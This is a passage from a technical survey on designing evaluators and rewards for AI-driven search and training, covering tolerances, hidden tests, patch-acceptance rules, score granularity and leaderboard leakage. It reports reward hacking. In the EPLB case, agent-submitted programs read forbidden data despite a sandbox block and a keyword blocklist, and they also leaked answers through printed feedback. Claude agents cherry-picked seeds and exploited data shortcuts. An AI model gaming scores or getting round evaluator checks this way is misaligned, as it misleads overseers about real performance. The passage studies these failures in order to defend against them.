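The 26-circle problem has the same difficulty, since an overlap tolerance of 0.000001 lets a candidate inflate the sum of the radii by 0.000013. AlphaEvolve's 2.6358 beat the earlier 2.6340 by 0.0018, about 140 times that inflation. The best packing from Ishibashi and colleagues' system, at 2.63599, beats AlphaEvolve's by about 0.0002, roughly 15 times that inflation. A tolerance of 0.000001 is therefore too small to explain either gap, but one of 0.000015 could explain the second. Anyone comparing two packings this close should recheck both under the same tolerance.

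Setting the tolerance to zero would reject good packings because of rounding. A better patch is to repair the packing before scoring it. Let $\delta$ be the smallest amount that makes every inequality hold when the evaluator subtracts it from all 26 radii. The score is then

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;-\; 26\,\delta.$$

As long as no radius is smaller than $\delta$, this is the score of a valid packing. If a packing's circles overlap by $10^{-15}$ only because of rounding, its score drops by about $10^{-14}$ and it stays in the search. Inflating the radii no longer helps, because in a packing whose circles already touch, adding $\varepsilon$ to every radius also raises $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$, which cancels the extra $26\varepsilon$.

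The evaluator must also avoid rounding errors of its own. It can round $\delta$ up slightly and then confirm the repaired packing with

$$(a_i-a_j)^2 + (b_i-b_j)^2 \;\ge\; (r_i+r_j)^2,$$

which needs no square roots. The numbers a computer stores are exact fractions, so it can check this inequality without any rounding.

### Hiding and randomising the tests

A candidate program with access to the test cases can store the answers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe this problem in EPLB, a load-balancing task in which a program places work and the evaluator scores the placement on the next recorded workload. The program is supposed to predict that workload, so it must not have access to it.

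The agent found two ways around this. Its own sandbox blocked access to the data, but the programs it submitted ran where they could read the file, and those that did raised the score from 0.25 to 0.44. A blocklist of forbidden keywords was too narrow to stop them. It checked for the text of the exploit but left the file accessible, and a program can assemble a file path from pieces.

The agent also exploited the evaluator's feedback. The evaluator returned whatever a candidate printed and ran the same workloads in the same order every time. Some candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates contained the answers. In the strongest run, this raised the score from 0.153, the best honest result, to 0.201. Farahbakhsh and colleagues replaced the private data with an empty folder and stopped returning printed output and error messages. This makes honest work somewhat harder, because an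 agent whose program crashes in the evaluator must now find out why without seeing the error.

Scores alone also reveal something about hidden tests, especially over thousands of evaluations. Randomising the tests helps, and *Frontier-Eng* uses several random seeds, randomised inputs or averages over several scenarios where the task allows it. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but a long search may adapt to those particular cases. Using new seeds prevents this but makes the scores noisy.

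Noise can cause false rejections. Suppose that 1,000 candidates are equally good and that each score has a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score will be about $3.2\sigma$ too high on average. A new candidate that really is better by $\sigma$ will usually score below that, and a search that keeps only the top scorer will discard it. Averaging each score over $m$ independent runs divides the error by $\sqrt{m}$ but takes $m$ times as long. Retesting only the leading candidates on fresh cases before the search builds on them takes less time.

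### Rejecting violations instead of deducting points

Many evaluators deduct points when a candidate breaks a rule, but the search will find candidates that gain more from breaking the rule than they lose. In circle packing, a candidate could put all 26 circles in the centre of the square, each with radius $1/2$. No circle crosses a wall, the radii add up to 13, and every pair overlaps by 1. If the evaluator deducts 10 times the worst overlap, this candidate still scores 3, well above any real record. Deducting 13 times the worst overlap reduces the score to zero, and for overlaps this is the same as the repair rule above. That deduction is safe because a valid packing achieves the remaining score, but few tasks have a deduction that matches a valid solution so neatly.

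*Frontier-Eng* keeps validity apart from the score. For each candidate $x_t$, the evaluator returns a score $s_t$ and a flag $v_t$, which is 1 if the candidate meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise. The result of a search is

$$s^* = \max_{t:\, v_t = 1} s_t,$$

so an invalid candidate can't win, whatever its score. In the battery task, the constraints include limits on voltage and temperature. If the evaluator only deducted points for each degree above the limit, a search could accept some overheating in return for faster charging. The encryption tasks work the same way, with speed counting only after the output has matched that of OpenSSL, a standard encryption library.

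In the speedrun environment, Jin and colleagues use a strict rule for accepting results but a looser one inside the search. A program has to reach a loss of 3.28 to count, but the archive ranks programs by average time per training step multiplied by final loss, where lower is better. Relative to the original step time, a program that needs 10% less time per step but only reaches a loss of 3.40 scores $0.9 \times 3.40 = 3.06$. This beats the 3.28 scored by a program that just meets the target at the original step time. The faster program could never count as a record, but it could rank above valid programs in the archive and influence later candidates.

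Strict rejection can also discard an invalid candidate that is one edit away from a very good one. For example, a circle packing with a single overlap might contain a new arrangement that works once one circle shrinks. *Frontier-Eng* partly avoids this loss by keeping invalid candidates, marked as invalid, in the history that the agent can draw on. It also starts every task from a valid design, so the agent never has to search for its first valid design without a meaningful score.

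Rejection also makes errors in the constraint more serious. With a strict overlap test, a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ can eliminate a record packing, whereas a small deduction would hardly change its score. It is therefore safest to reject solutions only when people are confident the evaluator measures the violation correctly.

### Testing a patch on a wrong answer and an unusual right one

False rejections are harder to notice than exploits. Exploits appear at the top of the score chart, where people look, while wrongly rejected good candidates are mixed in with the failures. Checks tuned to catch more bad candidates generally reject more good ones too. Testing a patch to the evaluator only on known exploits won't reveal these false rejections, because even an evaluator that rejected everything would pass that test.

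A minimal test of the evaluator needs a plausible wrong answer, which must fail, and a right answer that differs from the expected one, which must pass. For the circle evaluator, the wrong answer could be a packing with inflated radii, which must not raise its score, and the right answer could be the record packing turned by 90 degrees. An evaluator that compared coordinates with the known record would catch the first but wrongly reject the second.

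*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on an AI agent that operates desktop software, uses probes of this kind when it produces training tasks automatically. Each task comes with a checker, a program that tests whether the computer's final state shows that the agent succeeded. Suppose the task is to sort a spreadsheet by date and save it. A checker that compares the saved file byte for byte with a reference copy will catch an unsorted file, but it will also reject a correctly sorted file with slightly different formatting. The second probe is meant to detect this error.

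When the pipeline finds a faulty task, it makes a limited number of attempts to repair it. A repair can change the setup, the reference result, the checker or an ambiguous instruction, and every change must pass the probes again. The pipeline also undoes any change that improves one signal but makes the checker less able to observe the outcome or the task less faithful to its instruction. Only tasks with both positive and negative evidence go into the training set. It makes sense to repair instructions too, because a checker can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones if the task doesn't determine which are right.

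A single probe of each kind catches common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If a patched evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of good solutions, one randomly chosen good solution has a 5% chance of exposing the problem. The chance that $n$ of them all pass is $0.95^n$, so 59 are needed for a 95% chance of at least one false rejection. Deliberately unusual good solutions should expose the problem more often than random ones, because over-strict checks tend to reject those first.

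### A rule for accepting patches

One way to get enough probes is to keep every case from earlier repairs and test each new patch on all of them. Software developers do this with regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal rule for AI agents that do office work, such as writing reports from spreadsheets.

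Their system builds an evaluator for each task. A panel of LLMs first lists what a good result requires, and another component turns each requirement into a repeatable check. Each check returns a verdict with its evidence, or no verdict if the evidence is insufficient. The system then attacks the evaluator with three kinds of test case: good results, results with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other LLMs label these cases without seeing the evaluator or the verdict the attacker expects.

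Let $Q$ be all the cases collected so far, $G$ the cases in $Q$ that the current evaluator judges correctly, and $F$ the new cases it judges wrongly. For a proposed patch, let $\tilde G$ be the cases in $Q$ that the patched evaluator would judge correctly and $\tilde U$ those on which it would give no verdict. The system accepts the patch only if

$$G \subseteq \tilde G, \qquad F \cap \tilde G \ne \varnothing, \qquad \tilde U = \varnothing.$$

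The patch must not break any case the evaluator already got right, must fix at least one failure, and must leave no case unresolved. The implementation also requires the known labels to stay the same and new near misses around the repair to support it.

#### The weekly report

Feng and colleagues illustrate the need for such checks with a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. The report would pass a check that the file exists, and an LLM judge might also accept it. The following patches are invented examples of how the rule would handle this case. Suppose the team completed 39 of its 50 tasks, and the original check only looks for a percentage somewhere in the report.

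| Report states | Right verdict | Original check | Patch A: text must be "78%" | Patch B: compare percentages | Patch C: compare percentages or fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 78.0% | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 39 of 50 | pass | **fail** | **fail** | **no verdict** | pass |
| 92% | fail | **pass** | fail | fail | fail |
| 79% | fail | **pass** | fail | fail | fail |

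The bold entries are wrong or missing verdicts. The original check gets only the first two reports right. Patch A catches both false figures but fails the rule because it rejects "78.0%", which the original check had accepted. Patch B recomputes the rate from the source data and compares it with the percentage in the report. It still gets the first two reports right and catches the false figures, but it also fails the rule because it can't parse "39 of 50" and returns no verdict. Patch C also handles fractions and meets all three conditions.

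A version of Patch B that failed "39 of 50" outright, instead of returning no verdict, would meet all three conditions, because the original check already had that case wrong and the patch needs to fix only one failure. The rule would thus accept a patch that wrongly rejects "39 of 50" after refusing one that returned no verdict on it. People using such a rule should therefore look at the failures that remain after an accepted patch.

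If the evaluator changes only through this rule, the set of cases it judges correctly never shrinks, and each accepted patch adds at least one case to that set. The number of accepted patches therefore can't exceed the total number of cases collected by the end minus the number of cases the first evaluator judged correctly in the first round of attacks. The percentage of correct verdicts can still fall, because new attacks keep adding cases that the evaluator gets wrong.

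Feng and colleagues state three limits on this guarantee:

- "Correct" means agreement with labels that LLMs assigned, and the accuracy of those labels is unknown. The rule preserves a wrong label as firmly as a right one.
- The guarantee covers only the collected cases, so the evaluator may still misjudge new ones.
- It applies to repairs made while the system is testing the evaluator. Between rounds of work, the system may revise or rebuild the evaluator under other rules, which can lose cases.

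The label problem matters most for false rejections. If the labelling models share a bias against an unusual but valid kind of solution, the rule will keep rejecting solutions of that kind.

#### Results on two benchmarks

Feng and colleagues tested the system on two sets of office-type tasks. In each round, one agent produced three results: one from the task alone, one revised using the evaluator's feedback, and one using separate guidance. A panel of LLMs then chose among them using the evaluator's evidence. The baseline was the same agent working from the task alone.

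| | WorkBuddy Bench Office | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 104 |
| Mean score, baseline | 81.05 | 89.44 |
| Mean score, with Reward Engine | 82.21 | 91.47 |
| Gain (95% interval) | +1.16 (−1.60 to 3.96) | +2.03 (0.90 to 3.21) |
| Tasks passed in all three runs, baseline | 45.0% | 78.4% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs, with Reward Engine | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| Gain in percentage points (95% interval) | +9.0 (0.0 to 19.0) | +5.3 (−1.5 to 12.2) |

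The gain in mean score is clear on Claw-Eval but not on WorkBuddy, and the evidence for more consistent success is borderline on both. When the revised result was always delivered, without the selection step, more tasks passed in all three runs (56.0% and 87.5%), but mean scores were lower.

The experiment also compared how the evaluator and the benchmark's own grader ranked pairs of results. The evaluator did not reverse the grader's order for 82.3% of pairs on WorkBuddy and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. It may have been built with knowledge of some of these results, so agreement on new ones could be lower.

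These figures are for the whole system, which makes many more model calls than the baseline. Feng and colleagues did not compare the two with the same number of model calls, or test the system without the acceptance rule. The main support for the rule is therefore the reasoning behind it, and how many good solutions it saves in practice is still unknown.

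## Grading more finely: what the search gains and what it can exploit

An evaluator can judge every case correctly and still give the search too little information to guide it. The repaired check on the weekly report passes a completion rate of 78% and fails both 79% and 92%, although 79% is off by one point and 92% by fourteen. With only two levels, the check has the lowest useful granularity. If the evaluator deducted a point for each percentage point of error, 79% would score higher than 92%, and a search could improve the report step by step.

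A finer score is not necessarily more accurate. If the 78% is wrong, the finer score still measures each report's distance from it. Finer grading is also different from adding a criterion such as readability, which neither version measures. Adding a criterion often makes the grading finer too, because a checklist with $K$ yes/no items has $K+1$ possible totals, and each new item adds one more. But the extra level is useful only if the candidates differ on the new item.

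The scale printed in a rubric is only an upper limit on how finely a judge grades. A judge that can award anything from 0 to 100 points but gives almost every essay 80 or 85 has two levels in practice. A search depends on how many differences the score shows among its current candidates, and that number can shrink during a run even if nobody changes the rubric.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, put this formally. A score sorts all possible outputs into groups, and every output in a group gets the same reward. If $O_o$ is the group of outputs with score $o$, and $r(s)$ is the true reward of output $s$, the search sees only the group's average,

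$$R(o) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in O_o}[r(s)].$$

A finer score splits the groups into smaller ones. In this idealised picture, a split can only help, because each new group gets its own correct average. A real judge has to estimate those averages, and the smaller the groups, the smaller the differences it has to detect. Most of the case against finer scores comes from errors in these estimates.

### Why pass/fail stalls a search

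If a search draws eight candidates and all eight pass or all eight fail, it can only choose among them at random, as with the yes/no circle score. At the start of a hard task, all eight usually fail. Unless the evaluator gives partial credit, a program that passes 19 of 20 tests scores the same as one that passes none.

In reinforcement learning, the effect is visible in the formula for GRPO, a common method. The model writes $K$ responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with each other. Response $i$ gets the "advantage"

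$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{Std}(r_1, \dots, r_K) + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight responses pass, every $r_i$ equals $\bar r$, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

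All eight responses get the same verdict more often as the model improves. If each response passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$. A pass/fail reward that works well at first can therefore waste most of the later computation.

### Continuous scores in mathematics

The touching cylinders from Georgiev and colleagues' work with AlphaEvolve show how much a continuous score can add. Take infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, and let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the axes of cylinders $i$ and $j$. The two cylinders touch only if $d_{ij}$ is exactly 2. In almost every arrangement that a program might try, no pair touches, so an evaluator that counts touching pairs returns zero nearly everywhere. A score based on the distances, for example

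$$E = -\sum_{i<j} |d_{ij} - 2|,$$

improves with every small step in the right direction.

The finer score also measures closeness differently. With seven cylinders there are 21 pairs. An arrangement in which all 21 distances are 2.01 scores −0.21. One in which 20 pairs touch exactly and the last has a gap of 0.3 scores −0.3, so the first ranks higher even though none of its cylinders touch. A score of −0.000001 also doesn't prove that an exact solution exists nearby. It therefore makes sense to guide the search with the continuous score and accept results with the original test. Jin and colleagues similarly used a looser rule inside their speedrun search than for its records.

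Georgiev and colleagues tested programs over a range of problem sizes to find general patterns, and this also adds levels to the score. One of their problems was to find the smallest possible Kakeya sets in finite geometries, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. Each program's score was the average normalised size of its sets over many large primes, so a program that does well on most primes ranks above one that does well on a few.

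The evidence for continuous scores in mathematics is mostly experience of this kind. Georgiev and colleagues claim an advantage only "in some cases". They also report that AlphaEvolve does well when a smooth score lets it improve gradually, and sometimes struggles otherwise. That fits the argument above, but some of the problems without a smooth score may be harder for other reasons.

### Four ways to turn a judgment into a number

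Writing and other tasks that need a judge have no natural distance to measure, so the granularity depends on how the evaluator turns the judge's opinion into a score. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on writing and roleplay and compares four scoring mechanisms, each with its own typical failure.

| Mechanism | Score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scoring | average of marks between 0 and 1 on each criterion | saturation: good responses all get similar marks |
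| Checklist | share of yes/no items that the response meets | sparsity: few distinct values |
| Flaw penalty | full marks minus a deduction for each flaw, weighted by severity | excessive deductions |
| Pairwise comparison | share of other responses that it beats | dependence on which responses it meets |

A score can have many levels and still place a hack near the top of its scale. Li and colleagues applied the scoring mechanisms to the same writing samples, with 20 samples of each of five types. Samples with "fabricated authority", which look professional because of invented figures, citations or institutions, averaged 0.958 under the checklist, 0.709 under continuous scoring and 0.423 under the flaw penalty. Samples with leftover template text scored 0.942 under the checklist and 0.513 under the penalty. The checklist score was much lower, at 0.717, for samples that missed an explicit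 requirement.

Their measurements of saturation are less clear-cut than the table. They scored responses from a model before training and after 120 steps, using a fixed rubric for each prompt. With the checklist, the share of groups in which every response got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. With continuous scoring, it fell from 50% to 34%. The checklist therefore saturated during training, although saturation is supposed to be the typical failure of continuous scoring. Continuous scoring had also produced ties in half the groups before training began, which is surprising for a score with a continuous range.

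More specific criteria can separate responses more widely without a change in the scoring mechanism. On 128 writing samples, Li and colleagues compared general criteria with criteria written for the individual prompt, using the same continuous scorer for both. The average score gap between the best and worst response to a prompt grew from 0.064 to 0.093. The two sets of scores still correlated at about 0.82, so the ranking stayed broadly the same.

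### How EvoRS revises a reward during training

These results suggest that the right fix depends on why the scores are so close together. The rubric needs changing if its criteria are too general to capture the differences between responses, while the scoring mechanism needs changing if the judge detects those differences but still gives every response 0.8. EvoRS can therefore edit the whole reward system, represented as a small graph where some nodes score a response and others combine the scores.

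In the main experiments, the model in training is Qwen3-4B, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, does the scoring. Every five training steps, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, the "designer", goes through the following procedure:

1. It reads recent responses along with the score that each node gave them.
2. It names the main failure (hacking, missing coverage or too little separation) and the part of the graph that probably causes it. If the evidence is unclear, it changes nothing.
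3. It proposes several limited edits, such as rewording a criterion, adding a checklist or penalty, or changing how scores combine.
4. The system runs the old reward and each edited version on the same recent responses.
5. It adopts the edit that best repairs the failure without spoiling the scores of good responses or the separation within groups. If no edit is a clear improvement, the old reward stays.

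The fourth step, "matched replay", uses groups of responses with low, high or widely spread scores, along with randomly selected groups. In one writing run, it compared the versions on 48 responses to 12 prompts. An edit qualifies only if it runs without errors, keeps a minimum spread of scores, and worsens none of six reliability measures by more than 0.05. The reward stays fixed between revisions, so each five-step stretch is an epoch.

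One writing run shows the procedure dealing with both hacking and saturation. At step 5, the designer added criteria specific to each prompt. By step 15, it had noticed that responses with template text and unsupported precision were still scoring well. It added a penalty node and multiplied its output into the total,

$$r_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{guard}}, \qquad 0 \le h_{\text{guard}} \le 1,$$

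so that the penalty could lower a reward but never raise it. At step 50, the designer proposed a harsher penalty for generic padding, but replay showed that this would push the scores within each group closer together, and the system kept the old version. At step 60, it turned down another penalty that had begun to hit legitimate technical writing.

In roleplay, the designer found a group of responses whose scores differed by only about 0.01, although some moved the scene forward and others padded it with inner monologue. The designer then revised the criteria to reward concrete consequences. On the replayed cases, the average range of scores within a group rose modestly, from 0.197 to 0.218.

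### Results on writing and roleplay

Li and colleagues compared EvoRS with four other reward systems under the same training budget. Two used fixed rubrics and two adapted the criteria during training. Three LLM judges rated the trained models, and a separate LLM audit counted hacks and coverage failures. For writing, the hacks were fabricated authority, claims to have met the requirements, and optimising one visible feature at the expense of the rest. Coverage failures included unfilled placeholders and roleplay characters who contradicted the scene. The researchers defined these categories from the untrained model's outputs and hid them from the designer.

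| Reward system | Writing quality | Writing hacks (%) | Writing coverage failures (%) | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hacks (% of turns) | Roleplay coverage failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7 | 27.8 | 60.9 | 6.06 | 13.0 |
| Fixed general rubric (RLAIF) | 56.3 | 13.8 | 21.8 | 59.9 | 7.43 | 16.0 |
| Fixed rubric per prompt (RaR) | 56.5 | 14.7 | 29.5 | 60.0 | 8.52 | 22.0 |
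| Growing rubric (RLER) | 56.2 | 11.0 | 23.9 | 59.6 | 9.58 | 18.0 |
| Adaptive pairwise rubric (OpenRS) | 56.4 | 10.1 | 31.1 | 58.6 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 19.9 | 65.7 | 5.25 | 10.0 |

EvoRS improved the model's roleplay by 4.8 points, while the other four systems made it slightly worse than no training. EvoRS also beat the fixed per-prompt rubric in 145 of 194 conversations. A count of repeated sentences, which involves no judge, also favors EvoRS. They made up 7.0% of the untrained model's dialogue, between 10.9% and 23.1% under the other rewards, and 1.1% under EvoRS.

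On writing, EvoRS improves quality over the fixed per-prompt rubric by only 0.45 points, with 502 comparisons won and 463 lost. A difference that small could easily be chance. The drop in hacks from 14.7% to 6.5% is more convincing. That measurement depends on an LLM auditor, but in a blind check of 60 outputs, the human majority agreed with two of the auditing models about 90% of the time.

#### Using the final reward from the start

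If revising the reward helps only because it produces a better one, training on the final version from the start should work at least as well. Li and colleagues tested this by training a model from the start on EvoRS's final reward system. They also tested a version of EvoRS that could revise only the criteria.

| Version | Writing quality | Writing hacks (%) | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hacks (% of turns) | Roleplay coverage failures (%) |
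|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.25 | 10.0 |
| Revises criteria only | 56.6 | 6.0 | 61.2 | 6.54 | 8.5 |
| Final reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 5.4 | 60.6 | 7.17 | 15.3 |

In roleplay, using the fixed final reward erased the entire gain over the untrained model, probably because the designer had tuned that reward to tell apart the responses of a half-trained model, and early responses need different distinctions. In writing, the fixed final reward produced fewer hacks than the full system and lowered quality by only 0.7 points. These writing results don't really support Li and colleagues' conclusion that even a comprehensive fixed reward can't stay reliable on open-ended tasks. For writing, most of the protection seems to come from the final reward's contents, particularly the penalties, and people could keep those contents without revising the reward during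 training.

### Two other systems that refine their rubrics

Kim and colleagues argue that a fixed judge eventually lumps every improvement together as "good enough", so their Meta Policy Optimization uses a second LLM to supervise the judge. Every ten training batches, this LLM reads a sample of responses with their scores and the current rubric, then adds criteria, describes existing ones in more detail and widens the range of points. One run on essay writing included 40 revisions. In a final comparison judged by GPT-4o, the resulting model's essays beat those from models trained with fixed rubrics, including one written by a domain expert. Because the revisions add points to the total, the reward rises even when the essays stay the same, so the training curve alone doesn't show whether the essays improved. The system also has no counterpart to matched replay, so nothing prevents a new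 rubric from being worse than the old one.

SCORE trains a single model both to write research reports and to evaluate them. As evaluator, the model chooses and weights the criteria for each question, within limits that a separate fixed controller adjusts every five steps. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested SCORE with two base models in two research agents, and it scored highest overall in all four combinations. Its lead over DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, ranged from 0.06 to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, so in some settings the added complexity brought almost no improvement.

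SCORE's evaluator gets a higher reward when several reports written under the same rubric reach similar conclusions, which is meant to favour stable rubrics. But an undemanding rubric can also produce similar conclusions. When Zhu and colleagues stopped updating the report writer and trained only the evaluator, it learned to choose superficial criteria that produced consistent text, and the share of valid citations fell sharply. Agreement between reports is a poor measure of a rubric whose purpose is to tell them apart.

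### Selection rewards noise

Finer scores also give more influence to random errors, such as those from randomised tests. With 100 equally good candidates, the top score is about $2.5\sigma$ too high on average, where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the error. A pass/fail test would usually have given these candidates the same result, but with a finer score the search picks the top one and builds on it as if it were better.

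How much harm this does depends on how much the candidates really differ. Let their true quality have standard deviation $\sigma_q$. For the highest scorer of 100, the expected gain in true quality over the average candidate and the expected overstatement are

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{2.5\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} \approx \frac{2.5\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

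| Spread in true quality, $\sigma_q$ | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| $3\sigma$ | $7.1\sigma$ | $0.8\sigma$ |
| $1\sigma$ | $1.8\sigma$ | $1.8\sigma$ |
| $0.3\sigma$ | $0.2\sigma$ | $2.4\sigma$ |
| $0$ | $0$ | $2.5\sigma$ |

Early in a search, candidates differ widely, so noise in the evaluator's scores hardly matters. Later, the archive fills with similar candidates, and the same evaluator mostly selects those that scored well by luck. The best score keeps rising, which makes the problem hard to notice on a score chart.

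GRPO makes this worse because it divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but the judge gives seven of them 0.80 and one 0.81. The standard deviation is only about 0.0033, so the response scored 0.81 gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. The advantages would be the same if one response had passed and seven had failed. Rounding the scores to one decimal would make them all equal, so there would be no update, which is correct for equally good responses.

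A wide spread of scores is therefore not a good target in itself. In the roleplay experiment, one of the systems that adapted its criteria had about twice EvoRS's reward variance within prompts (0.0137 against 0.0063), but it produced lower quality and more hacks. EvoRS requires a minimum spread, which could in principle let through a reward that is merely noisier. To check, Li and colleagues had three LLMs rank 480 groups of writing responses without seeing the rewards. EvoRS's rewards agreed with those rankings better than the alternatives' rewards did at most stages of training. The rankings are only a rough standard, because humans who ranked 20 of the groups agreed with the LLMs on 71% of pairs (guessing would give 50%).

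### Precise feedback leaks the test

Noise misleads a search by accident, but a search can also exploit what exact scores reveal about hidden test examples.

The best-known analysis comes from machine learning competitions, where participants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows each submission's accuracy on hidden data. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack in *The Ladder*. Suppose the hidden data consist of 10,000 yes/no questions. A participant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps the ones that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set is right on only about 50.4% of the questions, but the vote combines these small chance advantages into a score of about 57%. On new questions, the combined answers would score 50%. In general, $k$ submissions against $n$ questions can inflate the score by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

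Their remedy is to publish less. The Ladder keeps a published best score $R$ and a step size $\eta$. For each new submission with test score $s$, it does the following:

- If $s > R + \eta$, it publishes $s$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, and this becomes the new $R$.
- Otherwise it publishes the old $R$ again.

With a step of two percentage points, the sets of random answers above would almost certainly all get a reported score of 50%, since a set would have to be four standard deviations above average to get a higher one. The participant couldn't tell the lucky sets from the unlucky ones. Rounding alone would protect less, because scores near a rounding boundary would still fall on one side or the other by luck.

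The proof limits how much participants can learn by counting the possible histories of the competition. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each published improvement is at least $\eta$, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ improvements. A history lists when each improvement came and what it was, so $k$ submissions allow roughly $(k/\eta)^{1/\eta}$ possible histories. For 1,000 submissions and $\eta = 0.02$, that is about $10^{235}$. If the leaderboard published exact scores on 10,000 questions, there would be about $10^{4000}$.

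Once the participants have settled on a strategy, each history leads to particular submissions, so a limit on histories is a limit on the submissions they could ever make. For any single one of these, the chance that its test score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Adding up these chances over all possible submissions still gives a small number if $\varepsilon^2 n$ is large compared with $(1/\eta)\log(k/\eta)$. The published score can also be off by about $\eta$ because of the step. Balancing the two errors gives Blum and Hardt's bound. With a suitable $\eta$, the published best score stays, with high probability, within a constant multiple of

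$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true score of the best submission so far, however cleverly participants use the feedback.

For $k = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this expression is about 0.12, so the guarantee is loose. It is still useful because the expression grows slowly with $k$. A million submissions would raise it to only 0.13, while the quantity $\sqrt{k/n}$ that governs the attack would grow about 32 times. However, the Ladder does not register real improvements smaller than the step. It also publishes only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard but not for an archive that needs to rank its weaker candidates.

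### Anthropic's automated researchers

A recent experiment at Anthropic shows what happens when capable agents get exact scores from a hidden test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}},$$

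where each term is an accuracy on test data. The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and got the PGR back each time.

After 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best PGR on a dataset of chat preferences was 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Wen and colleagues call the test set held-out, but its results guided the agents throughout, so it isn't held-out in the sense used here. Results on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets, while a second one worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried another of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on a production model, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The agents had clearly found some real improvements, but these probably carry over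 less well than a PGR of 0.97 would suggest.

The agents also hacked the score. They repeatedly tried different random seeds and picked the ones that scored well, deliberately selecting on noise. They also exploited shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could label solutions without using the weak model. On the coding task, they grouped solutions by which LLM had written them and worked out which groups were more often right.

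Capping submissions did little to stop this. Wen and colleagues report that a cap suppressed the hacks only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared. Blum and Hardt's attack suggests one reason. Its gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so cutting them tenfold reduces the inflation only about threefold. A cap should be even less effective against the data shortcuts, because an agent needs only a few exact scores to confirm that a shortcut works.

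EdgeBench uses coarser feedback, which limits what each submission reveals. This should work well against choosing seeds, as long as the scoring step is larger than the differences between seeds. It would not have stopped the shortcuts, such as labelling mathematics solutions by the most common answer, which raises the score enough to show up at any practical step size. That problem calls for a patch to the test data.

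### When to refine and when to coarsen

Scoring a sample of current candidates twice, with fresh test cases or a fresh run of the judge, is a quick way to check whether a finer scale could help. If the two scores for the same candidate differ about as much as the scores of different candidates, more decimals will only add noise. If the scores are stable but many candidates tie, a finer scale may help, provided that the tied candidates differ in quality. People can check this by ranking some of them without seeing the scores. If they agree on which are better, the scores leave out differences that matter, and people's reasons will often show whether the evaluator needs more levels or a new criterion. If they can't agree, the candidates may be equally good for practical purposes.

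Exact evaluators are a special case. The circle-packing score has no random error and no hidden examples to leak, so the search can safely use all the score's digits down to the size of the overlap tolerance. A step of two percentage points would be far too coarse there, since AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by only 0.07%.

When scores come from a limited set of examples, one evaluator can serve both needs by splitting the examples into two parts. The search gets detailed scores on one part, which it is expected to overfit gradually, and an occasional coarse score on the other. The coarse score needs a step well above the noise. Suppose the current record's true quality is known, and the search tries 1,000 candidates that are no better. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single test, the chance that at least one candidate appears to beat the record is 74%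 with a step of $3\sigma$ and about 3% with a step of $4\sigma$. But with the $4\sigma$ step, a single test would almost never detect a real improvement of $1\sigma$. Averaging 16 independent tests cuts the noise to a quarter, so a step of four standard deviations in the averaged score equals only $1\sigma$. Because this takes 16 tests per candidate, it makes sense only for the few that already lead on the detailed score.

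## Comparing against stronger baselines and opponents

A baseline can be a record that new candidates have to beat by a set margin. Once most candidates beat it, people can replace it with a stronger one. The effect on the search depends on how the evaluator uses the baseline.

### Threshold, divisor and opponent

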